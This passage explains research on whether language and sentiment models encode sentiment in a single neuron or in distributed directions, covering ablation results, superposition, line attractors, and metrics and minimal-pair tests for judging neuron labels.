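Even if 90% of neurons each have one job, it isn't necessarily any neuron's job to detect sentiment. In a hypothetical classifier, every neuron could respond to one specific kind of praise or complaint, such as praise for the acting or complaints about the price. Suppose a review activates seven praise neurons, which each add 0.4 to the log-odds that the review is positive, and three complaint neurons, which each subtract 0.4. The total is 1.6, a probability of 0.83. Removing one praise neuron lowers the probability to 0.77. Every neuron in this classifier has a clear label, but none is a sentiment detector, because a cut-off on any one of them would fail on reviews that don't mention its topic.

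A network could have one excellent sentiment unit even if nobody can interpret its other 4,095 units. Radford and colleagues' finding would therefore stand even if Cammarata's estimate turned out to be far too high.

One of Cammarata's findings suggests that a general sentiment neuron is less likely in large models. When Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broad neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If sentiment follows the same pattern, a broad unit for good and bad reviews would be more typical of a small network, and a large one would have several narrower units instead. The essay, which thezvi quotes, describes a language-model neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of finding that a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata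 reports that neurons like this, for particular feelings and social cues, are among the most common. When active, this neuron would be a good sign of a favourable review, but it would miss nearly all other praise.

Transformers may also have less need for a single unit that keeps a running total. An LSTM must carry information about earlier words forward in its cells, whereas a transformer can access those words directly. Its neurons can each add a small amount to the residual stream, where the amounts accumulate without passing through any single unit.

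Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. If sentiment works the same way in large models, individual neurons could be easy to interpret even though no single one determines whether the model classifies a review as favourable.

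## The case that sentiment is spread across many units

Proponents of the opposing view agree that some units track sentiment closely. They argue that each is one of many units carrying the same signal, and that the signal is a direction in the space of all these units' activations. If they are right, a classifier should do nearly as well without its best sentiment unit. The 2017 study did not test this prediction, but two researchers at the Toronto company Kira Systems later tested it on the same network.

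### Deleting the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the released weights of the 2017 network and trained logistic regressions on the final values of its units. They compared classifiers that had all 4,096 units, all but the sentiment unit, or the sentiment unit alone:

| Units available | SST | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
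|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On all four datasets, the other 4,095 units did better together than the sentiment unit did alone, and deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points. The remaining units hold enough sentiment information to replace it, so the original claim that this unit holds almost all of the model's sentiment information can't be right. Donnelly and Roegiest also suggest that the unit can make a classifier worse, but their evidence is a gain of 0.11 points on SST when it is deleted, or about two sentences in a test set of roughly 1,900.

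They then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units. The accuracies were roughly normally distributed, and most were higher than that of the sentiment unit alone, which fell in the lower tail. Each set had a 100 in 4,096 chance of including the sentiment unit, so only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would be expected to include it.

In another experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each unit by itself. Most units predicted sentiment poorly, but some rivalled the sentiment unit. This challenges the idea of a unique detector more directly than the random sets do, because it compares individual units with each other.

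They also deleted each unit in turn and trained a new classifier every time. The best result on SST was 92.15%, after deleting a unit that was barely better than chance on its own. That improvement of 0.39 points is about seven more sentences classified correctly, and chance could easily produce a gain that large in the best of 4,096 trials, so it does not show that the unit had been doing harm. Deleting several such units together brought no substantial improvement.

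How far one unit stands out also depends on how we combine each unit's values across a review. The results above use each unit's value at the end of the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's values over the whole text, more units received large weights. Accuracy rose slightly on IMDB, to 92.82%, and fell by about 2 to 5 points on the three datasets of shorter texts.

### What the deletions leave open

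Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, which limits what their results can show. Suppose units A and B are both +1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, and a classifier gives A a weight of 4 and B a weight of zero. If we set A to zero and keep the weights, the log-odds are zero for every review and the classifier can only guess. If we delete A and train again, the new classifier gives B a weight of 4 and accuracy stays the same. The original classifier relied entirely on A in both cases. Unchanged accuracy after retraining therefore shows that other units carry the information, but not whether the original classifier used the deleted one.

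It is also unclear how the information reached the other units. The researchers removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs only after the network had processed each review with the unit in place. In an LSTM, each cell's output feeds into the other cells at the next step, so the other units may hold sentiment partly because the sentiment unit passed it on. A better test would hold the sentiment unit at a neutral value while the network processes each review, then train a classifier on the other units.

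A classifier that uses 100 units has an advantage over one that uses a single unit, because it can average out the units' errors. If two classes have normal distributions with equal spread, 88.52% accuracy requires their means to be 2.4 standard deviations apart. Combining n equally good units with independent errors multiplies this gap by √n, so 100 units could reach the same accuracy with a gap of only 0.24 standard deviations each. A single unit with that gap would be right about 55% of the time.

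So a hundred nearly useless units could together match the sentiment unit. Real units have correlated errors, so each would have to be somewhat more accurate than this. The result supports the claim that traces of sentiment are present throughout the network, which is weaker but more important than the claim that the sentiment unit is ordinary. The sentiment unit is still exceptional, because it comes close to a random set of 100 on its own.

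### Rotating the hidden space

There is also a geometric reason to expect sentiment to be spread out. A linear classifier's score, apart from the bias, is w · h, the sum of each unit's activation times its weight. If we rotate the activations and the weights together, every score stays the same. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so

(Qw) · (Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w · h

Suppose the first of two units tracks sentiment and the second tracks the length of a review. Their activations are 0.8 and 0.4, and their weights are 2 and 0, so the score is 1.6. A 45-degree rotation gives:

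| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations before | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
| Weights before | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.6 |
| Activations after | 0.28 | 0.85 | |
| Weights after | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.6 |

After the rotation, the first unit is proportional to sentiment minus length and the second to sentiment plus length. Neither is a sentiment detector, yet the classifier makes the same predictions. The readout would work equally well with sentiment along any direction.

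Someone who examines only individual units can miss a concept that is present. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network whose units at first seem not to match the concepts under study. After a change of basis, which describes the same activations using different axes, the first dimension equals one input and the second equals the other.

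The argument shows only that sentiment need not line up with a single unit. If the sentiment direction were random, no unit would stand out in a large network. With 4,096 units, a random direction of length 1 typically has a weight of about 1/64 (0.016) on each unit, and its largest weight is around 0.06. A unit that reaches over 91% accuracy on IMDB by itself is hard to explain this way, so something in the 2017 network probably favoured individual units.

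The most likely cause is that networks apply nonlinear functions to each unit separately. ReLU changes activations of 1 and −1 to 1 and 0. But if we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Rotation therefore changes what the network computes, so the axes of the units are no longer interchangeable with other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and point out that it makes alignment with units possible but does not guarantee it. Word vectors do not pass through such a function, so there is no reason to expect their individual numbers to mean anything.

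The L1 penalty in the 2017 study also favours single units, but it acts only on the classifier, which was fitted after the network had finished training. Any sentiment unit it revealed must therefore have already existed.

*Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the 256 units of one layer in AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that interpretability fell as the rotation grew larger. If all directions were equally interpretable, rotation would have made no difference overall. The units were therefore more interpretable than arbitrary directions, though not necessarily the most interpretable directions available.

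### Adding up evidence along a line

The rotation argument only shows what is possible. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) give evidence that trained sentiment classifiers use a shared direction. They trained four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to label Yelp, IMDB and SST reviews as positive or negative.

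In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the activations of individual units looked hard to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. Before training, the states varied in many more directions.

The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives no further input. They found about 500 for each type of network. In the Yelp LSTM these lay along a nearly straight line, an arrangement called a line attractor, and the line pointed in the same direction as the readout weights. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. Because the state stays where the last informative word left it, its position on the line works as a running total.

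To measure how long the total lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear system. In such a system, the effect of a word along a particular direction is multiplied by a constant λ at every later step. The corresponding memory, in words, is

τ = |1 / ln |λ||

Along the line, the time constant τ was about 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of 0.999. About 84% of the original effect remains after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. For the next two slowest directions, τ was around 100 words, so about 17% remains after the same 175 words. Effects along the other directions faded faster.

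A line attractor would explain why so many units predict sentiment. If the states stay close to a line, each unit's activation is roughly a constant plus some multiple of the position on the line. Any unit whose multiple isn't close to zero will rank reviews in nearly the same order as the line, or in the reverse order. A plot of such a unit's activations could show separate peaks for positive and negative reviews, and one could call the unit a sentiment detector. But deleting it would make little difference, because hundreds of other units would give the same ranking.

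This explanation is incomplete, though, because the researchers compared the line with the readout weights but not with the axes of individual units. If the line ran exactly along one unit's axis, the dynamics would be the same, but that unit would be the detector. Their networks also had only to classify sentiment, whereas the 2017 network had to predict text, which required keeping track of much more.

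The line doesn't fully explain the classifiers either. The linear approximation had an error of around 10% on a single step, and these errors built up over a whole review, so it classified much worse than the real network. A running total of good and bad words also can't handle "not bad". The researchers suspected an additional mechanism for negation because the LSTMs and GRUs beat a word-counting classifier by a few points. Their accuracy table shows this advantage mainly on Yelp, where the best network reached 95.84% and word counting 93.37%. On IMDB, word counting beat all four networks.

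*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for this mechanism using an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with short-lived directions, some associated with "not" and one with "extremely". So a network can need additional directions to process modifiers even when it represents sentiment along only one.

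### A sentiment direction in language models

A 2023 paper on sentiment by Tigges and colleagues is among the best evidence for a shared direction in transformers. They started with short template reviews such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled in with positive or negative words. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separated the positive reviews from the negative ones.

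Five methods for finding a sentiment direction apparently found roughly the same one in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. One method takes the difference between the average activations for positive and negative text, another uses the weights of a logistic regression, and a third uses the main axis of variation in the activations. The five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means identical, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

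To test whether the direction affects predictions, they used what they call directional patching. Suppose the residual stream has a value of 3 along the sentiment direction after a positive phrase and −3 after a negative one. The researchers change −3 to 3 and leave every other direction alone. They then check whether the model switches from "Negative" to "Positive". The table shows how often predictions switched in Pythia-1.4b, an open language model, using the best layer for each method:

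| Direction | Template reviews | SST phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Two-group clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Main axis of variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Changing one number at each position in one layer was often enough to reverse the prediction, so the 53.5% is impressive for a direction fitted to a few template sentences. But only the method that searched directly for an effect on the output reached that figure, and the researchers acknowledge that this method can overfit or push activations outside their normal range. The other four methods had much smaller effects on SST, though still far larger than that of the random direction.

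When the successful method could use two or three dimensions, the share of SST predictions that switched fell to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively. This supports the idea that the part of the sentiment signal that carries over to new text is mostly one-dimensional.

In a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, the researchers removed the sentiment direction from every token in every layer. On SST reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, because the model had stored a summary of the preceding words there. Sentiment was therefore spread across positions in the text as well as across units.

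The sentiment direction was spread across many of the residual stream's dimensions, as Tigges and colleagues expected. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so this finding doesn't rule out a sentiment neuron in the MLP blocks, which do have one. Such a neuron would also be consistent with a sentiment direction, because a single unit is a direction with one nonzero weight.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, examined some of the neurons whose output weights align most closely with the sentiment direction. One activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "would not hesitate". Another activates on negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", and a third on "but" after "not bad". These examples come from the extreme end of the distribution, and the paper calls them anecdotal. They suggest that each neuron has a narrow, readable function and that the general sentiment signal exists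 only in the direction to which they all contribute.

### How much one direction leaves out

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single direction is enough to represent sentiment in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write matched positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. The accounts were written in four tones, including formal and casual, and for four audiences, including specialists and children. The researchers then subtracted the activations for each negative account from those for its positive partner, using versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 to 8 billion weights.

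Averaged over events, these differences pointed the same way across tones and audiences. Their median cosine similarity to a shared sentiment direction, fitted on other events, was between 0.953 and 0.975. For individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. (Lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so removing 19% of the squared length leaves √0.81, or 90%, of the length.)

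Most of what remains may not concern sentiment. A positive and a negative account of the same event use different words and describe different outcomes, and those differences cancel out in an average over many pairs but not in a single pair. More importantly, the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Removing three specific dimensions reduced measures of this pattern to between 46% and 64% of their original level, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

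Du and colleagues also steered Llama towards a target tone while it wrote. A judging model preferred the steered text for tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered texts kept the requested sentiment. This shows that tone can change without changing sentiment. The result is weaker evidence that the representation of sentiment depends on tone, because the researchers computed the steering directions by averaging over positive and negative accounts. Still, the earlier analysis suggests that the difference between praise and criticism varies slightly between formal and casual writing, so no single unit or direction could fully describe it.

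### Superposition and polysemantic units

The superposition hypothesis gives a more general reason to doubt that sentiment has its own unit. If a network represents more features than it has units, it can't have a separate unit for each feature. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can represent the extra features by using directions that overlap slightly, as long as few features are present at once.

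Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we multiply the two activations by that feature's direction, add the results and apply ReLU:

| Text contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Praise | Delivery | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
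| Praise and delivery | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are perfect because ReLU removes the small negative values from the other two. When praise and delivery occur together, they interfere and each reading falls by half. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of texts, so the network can represent a third feature with little interference. If each appears in half of all texts, two or more coincide in half of them.

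Unit 1 is polysemantic in this example. It is most active for praise, but it also takes negative values for delivery and recipes. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it most would call it a praise detector. A classifier that used this unit alone would confuse texts about delivery with texts about recipes, although the two units together distinguish all three features.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it. One experiment used 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important. A linear version never did this because it had no ReLU to remove the interference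 between overlapping features.

These results suggest that a network trained on reviews is unlikely to represent sentiment in superposition. The small networks gave a feature its own direction when it was common and important for the task, and nearly every review expresses an opinion that matters for the task. Superposition is more plausible in a general language model, because most general text is neither praise nor complaint, and the small networks overlapped more features as features became rarer. Even if sentiment has its own direction, it need not have its own unit, as the rotation argument shows.

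Polysemantic units are also weak evidence for superposition. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, each unit mixed sentiment with review length, even though there were two units for two features. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists superposition among the results that probably carry over to real networks, separate from those that are much less certain, and cites polysemantic neurons in image models and in the first MLP layer of language models as consistent with it. Cammarata has since disputed how common such neurons are.

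### Comparing units with other directions

If single units are a poor basis for explaining a network, other directions in its activations should explain it better. Two recent comparisons found that they do, but both studied image classifiers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In one layer, 42 components covered 80% of the variation, while covering the same share took 2,782 neurons.

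The size of that gap shows how strongly the neurons' activations were correlated. But principal components could not have lost this comparison, because by definition no other set of the same number of perpendicular directions covers more variation. Dey and colleagues also ran two tests that the components could have lost. In most layers, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the most variable neurons. They also showed 22 people pairs of image sequences, one in order and one shuffled, and asked which changed smoothly. On average, people did better with sequences based on components, though the sample was small.

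Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Other participants did the same for directions from dictionary learning, a method that breaks a layer's activations into a small set of recurring patterns. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by noticing that one group showed, say, monkeys and the other didn't. The next two therefore matched the subjects of the images more closely:

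| Image classifier | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the neurons were still fairly readable. Colin and colleagues derived each dictionary direction from the 300 images that most activated a particular neuron. A neuron that responds to several patterns would therefore be compared with a direction chosen to isolate one of them. This is a fair test of whether dictionary learning can separate the patterns in a mixed neuron, but it doesn't test whether a concept chosen in advance, such as sentiment, has its own neuron.

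The evidence from text is more mixed. According to Colin and colleagues, an earlier comparison in a language model also favoured dictionary directions, but it relied on one person's ratings of 162 neurons and directions. By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons could isolate small circuits as well as sparse-autoencoder features could. Even if directions are easier to interpret on average, one unit in a particular classifier could track sentiment very well.

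## Testing whether a unit responds to sentiment or to something that accompanies it

Favourable reviews contain more words of praise than unfavourable ones and have higher star ratings. They may also differ in topic, length or where the reviewer puts the verdict. A unit that responds to any of these differences will correlate with sentiment to some extent, and it can be hard to distinguish from a unit that responds to sentiment itself when tested on only one dataset.

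### What a list of top examples leaves out

Researchers usually try to find out what a unit responds to by sorting texts by its activation and reading the top ten or twenty. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 reviews are favourable and that the ten highest activations all come from very favourable ones. The unit might be active on every favourable review, or only on those ten. The list also leaves out the middle of the range, where most activations lie.

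*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) discusses absorption, one known cause of misses. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature for mathematics can fail to activate on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. The training penalty on active features encourages this. Ordinary hidden units are usually trained without such a penalty, but if a praise unit did fail to activate on praise for acting, its top examples would not show the failure.

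A unit's top examples can also suggest a meaning that the unit doesn't have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the language model BERT. By "neuron" they mean one of the 768 numbers in the model's final summary of a sentence. The top sentences for neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three sources, and any one of these themes would have supported a confident label. Those from the question site Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

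To see how common this is, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they shared. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

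If the sentences share a pattern, that is good evidence that they were not drawn at random, but it isn't evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary combination of neurons. Each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so those furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and to have something in common. The sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest out for each source. Readers may have imagined some of the patterns, since one person found an average of 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

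The same paper contains a better test, because it uses the whole range of activations. The researchers divided the sentences from each source into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed in any one source, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% changed in the same direction in all four sources, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons have a consistent relation to some words. A sentiment unit can be tested the same way, by checking whether the share of favourable texts rises steadily across the five groups in every dataset.

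Tigges and colleagues checked their sentiment direction in a similar way. They divided its range in GPT-2 small into 20 equal intervals, drew 20 tokens from each and had GPT-4 label them. Words at one end were mostly negative and words at the other mostly positive, but the large middle region contained mostly neutral words instead of mildly positive or negative ones. A moderate value therefore didn't reliably indicate moderate sentiment. Even among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end, the direction gave the wrong sentiment for 11% to 22%, depending on the method used to find it.

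### Precision, recall and base rates

Suppose we say that a unit fires when its activation is above some cut-off, and we want to know whether it detects strongly positive sentences. Two measures describe its errors:

precision = strongly positive sentences on which it fires / all sentences on which it fires

recall = strongly positive sentences on which it fires / all strongly positive sentences

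A list of top examples estimates precision at a very high cut-off and leaves recall unknown.

Precision depends on how common the target is. Take a unit that fires on 90% of strongly positive sentences and 10% of all others, and suppose that 5% of sentences are strongly positive. Among 1,000 sentences, we would expect:

| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
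| Other | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The unit fires on 45 of the 50 strongly positive sentences, a recall of 90%, but also on 95 of the other 950. Its precision is therefore 45/140, or 32%. If half the sentences were strongly positive, the same unit would have a precision of 90%. To reach that precision at the 5% base rate, it would have to fire on only about 0.5% of the other sentences, rather than 10%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the unit classifies 900 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, while a rule that never fires would classify 950 correctly.

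A unit can therefore look much more selective on a balanced set of positive and negative reviews than it would on general text. Most text that a language model processes is neither praise nor complaint, so a unit with this error rate would fire mainly on text that is neither.

A third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), doesn't require choosing a cut-off. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of other sentences on which the unit fires, for every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a random strongly positive sentence has a higher activation than a random other sentence, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1, because the unit still separates the two groups perfectly, but with the opposite sign. Arora and colleagues list neurons with AUCs of 0 and 1 in a test of how well neurons distinguish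 languages.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. If the unit in the example has only two possible activations, its AUC is 0.90 whether 5% or 50% of sentences are strongly positive. This makes AUC useful for comparing units across datasets, but it doesn't show what share of a unit's activations are false alarms. A high AUC also doesn't determine how the unit should be labeled. One of the neurons with an AUC of 1.000 for Arabic had a much narrower automatic description, which mentioned grammatical forms in religious or formal Arabic.

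### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences contain praise, and a unit fires on exactly those 100. We can compare the correct label, "contains praise", with one that covers only 50 of these sentences and one that covers all 100 plus another 100. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Label | Sentences it covers | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
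|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the acting | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Praise | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any opinion | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Suppose a unit fires on all praise and nothing else. Its precision is the same for the labels "praise" and "any opinion", because all praise is opinion. Its recall is the same for "praise" and "praise for the acting", because it fires on every example of both. AUC is only slightly lower for "praise for the acting" than for "praise", and the gap shrinks as praise becomes rarer. F1 is highest for "praise", the correct label, because it combines precision and recall.

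*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this idea into two sanity checks. One randomly removes half of a correct label's examples, which makes the label too narrow. The other doubles the number of examples by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A trustworthy score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed both checks: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of sentences where the concept is present and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true). Precision, recall, accuracy and AUC each failed at least one check. The paper treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so what it calls precision is recall when the unit is treated as the detector, and vice versa.

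Most failures came from concepts rare in the test data. When a concept occurred in more than 10% of inputs, nearly all the scores could detect an overly broad label. The choice of score therefore matters less for "positive" in a balanced set of film reviews than for "strong praise" in ordinary text.

Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against testing a label on a mixture of top examples and random texts, a common way to save effort. Correlation passed both checks when they drew all the texts at random, but it failed to detect overly broad labels when half the texts were top examples. They also tested how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function was already known. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, but fell to 0.66 with the mixed sample.

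*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies features from crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. To check a feature's label, it gives a language model 10 top examples and 15 random ones and asks which are which. One sample label describes idioms that convey positive sentiment. The broader label "idioms" would probably pass this test too, because few random snippets contain any idiom.

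Stricter tests have given worse results. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on all the texts that fit GPT-4's descriptions and no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. Oikarinen and colleagues think the discrepancy arose because the original scores were calculated from mixed samples.

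Giving a neuron several labels can still leave most of the variation in its activation unexplained. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models to split each neuron's description into separate meanings and revise the wording using the neuron's measured activations. They found about two to five meanings per neuron. After revision, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer. Even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for only about 44% of the variation in activation.

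### Texts that separate sentiment from its companions

If sentiment and praise words always occur together in the test set, a good score doesn't show which one the unit responds to. Separating them requires texts in which one occurs without the other. The simplest are minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one respect. "The battery lasts two days" and "The battery lasts two minutes" have the same topic and nearly the same length, and neither contains a word of praise or blame. Topic, length and words of praise or blame therefore can't explain the result if a unit has consistently higher activations on the favourable text in many such pairs.

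We also need pairs that keep the sentiment and change the companion, such as "The battery lasts two days" and "The battery is superb". A unit that responds only to sentiment should change little between them. Different companions call for different comparisons:

| Companion | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Praise words | The same sentiment with and without them |
| Star rating | Praise and complaint from reviews with the same rating |
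| Topic | Favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same product |
| Length | The same review with and without extra neutral sentences |
| Position | The same sentences in a different order |

SST labels individual phrases, so a favourable phrase in an unfavourable sentence can show whether a unit responds to the phrase or to the sentence as a whole.

Negation separates sentiment from individual words, but "not good" is not enough by itself. According to *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024), negation is a strong cue for negative sentiment, and models may confuse the two. A unit could pass the "not good" test simply because "not" lowers its activation. Three invented units show why "not bad" is needed too:

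| Text | Unit that ignores "not" | Unit that treats "not" as a complaint | Sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| not good | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| not bad | −1 | −2 | 0.4 |

The second unit correctly has a lower activation on "not good" than on "good", but it treats "not bad" as worse than "bad". A single number summarises the test:

(good − not good) − (bad − not bad)

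It is zero for the first two units and 3 for the sentiment unit. More generally, it is zero for any unit that only adds a fixed amount for each word, so a value well above zero means that "not" changes the effect of the next word.

The result also depends on where we read the unit. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples of negation in GPT-2 small, including the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the value along the sentiment direction at the negated word switched from one sentiment to the other in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models construct a representation of the negated meaning and move it to the last token. An early-layer unit could therefore fail the test at the word "good" even if the model handles "not good" correctly. Reading units at the end of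 the text is fairer, at least for units in later layers.

Sarcasm is harder because the words may be entirely favourable. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a project that controls a robot's face from a language model's hidden states, used 200 matched sets of three sentences, with one sarcastic, one sincerely positive and one literally negative sentence in each. At the same positive word, the estimated pleasantness was on average 0.22 lower in the sarcastic sentence than in the sincere one. This is evidence that context affects the estimate, though a lower value is a weaker result than a reversal. A test of a sentiment unit should also check whether the unit's response to the sarcastic sentence is closer to its response to the negative sentence than to its response to the sincere one. The *Emo-H2A* estimate combines many units, so it doesn't show that any single unit can pass this test.

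Some reviews express sentiment through comparisons or facts. Donnelly and Roegiest found one suggesting that a film was what you would get by putting Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas in a blender. Classifiers based on the 2017 network misclassified it whether they used the units' final values or their averages over the text. Across four datasets, the two kinds of classifier shared 30% to 40% of their errors. When a whole classifier fails on such texts, a single unit's failure does not suggest that another unit detects sentiment better, but it is still a reason to give the unit a narrower label, such as "explicit praise".

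Finally, the unit should work on a different kind of text. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot and a complaint about a car's steering, so a unit that has only learned the word will make mistakes when the domain changes. Testing on general text, including code, can expose larger errors. The polarity neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* also responds to minus signs in code, which film reviews would not reveal. Its input weights match the words "negative" and "positive", so it could easily be mistaken for a sentiment unit.

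### Adding one word to the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the effect of position by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example. They did this both for classifiers that used the units' final values and for those that used averages. For IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as the others, they also tried adding ten words. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

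| Values used | Added text | SST | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB, one word | IMDB, ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | None | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 | 92.28 |
| Final | Positive | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 91.16 | 50.30 |
| Final | Negative | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 90.69 | 53.17 |
| Average | None | 88.03 | 82.97 | 89.52 | 92.82 | 92.82 |
| Average | Positive | 89.13 | 82.88 | 90.05 | 92.87 | 89.73 |
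| Average | Negative | 89.02 | 83.63 | 90.98 | 92.91 | 92.68 |

When the classifier used final values, adding a single "Wonderful" at the end reduced accuracy on SST almost to chance. If the added text decided every prediction, the classifier would get each review right in either the positive or the negative version but not both, so the accuracies for the two versions would add up to 100%. For ten words on IMDB they add up to 103.5%, so the ending almost completely determined the prediction. For one word on SST they add up to 124.3%, compared with about 183.5% if the classifier had ignored the word.

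Averaging across characters kept accuracy on SST at 89.13%, partly because one word has little effect on an average. In a 100-character sentence, "Wonderful" supplies fewer than a tenth of the averaged values. The result therefore doesn't show that averages represent the meaning of a sentence better.

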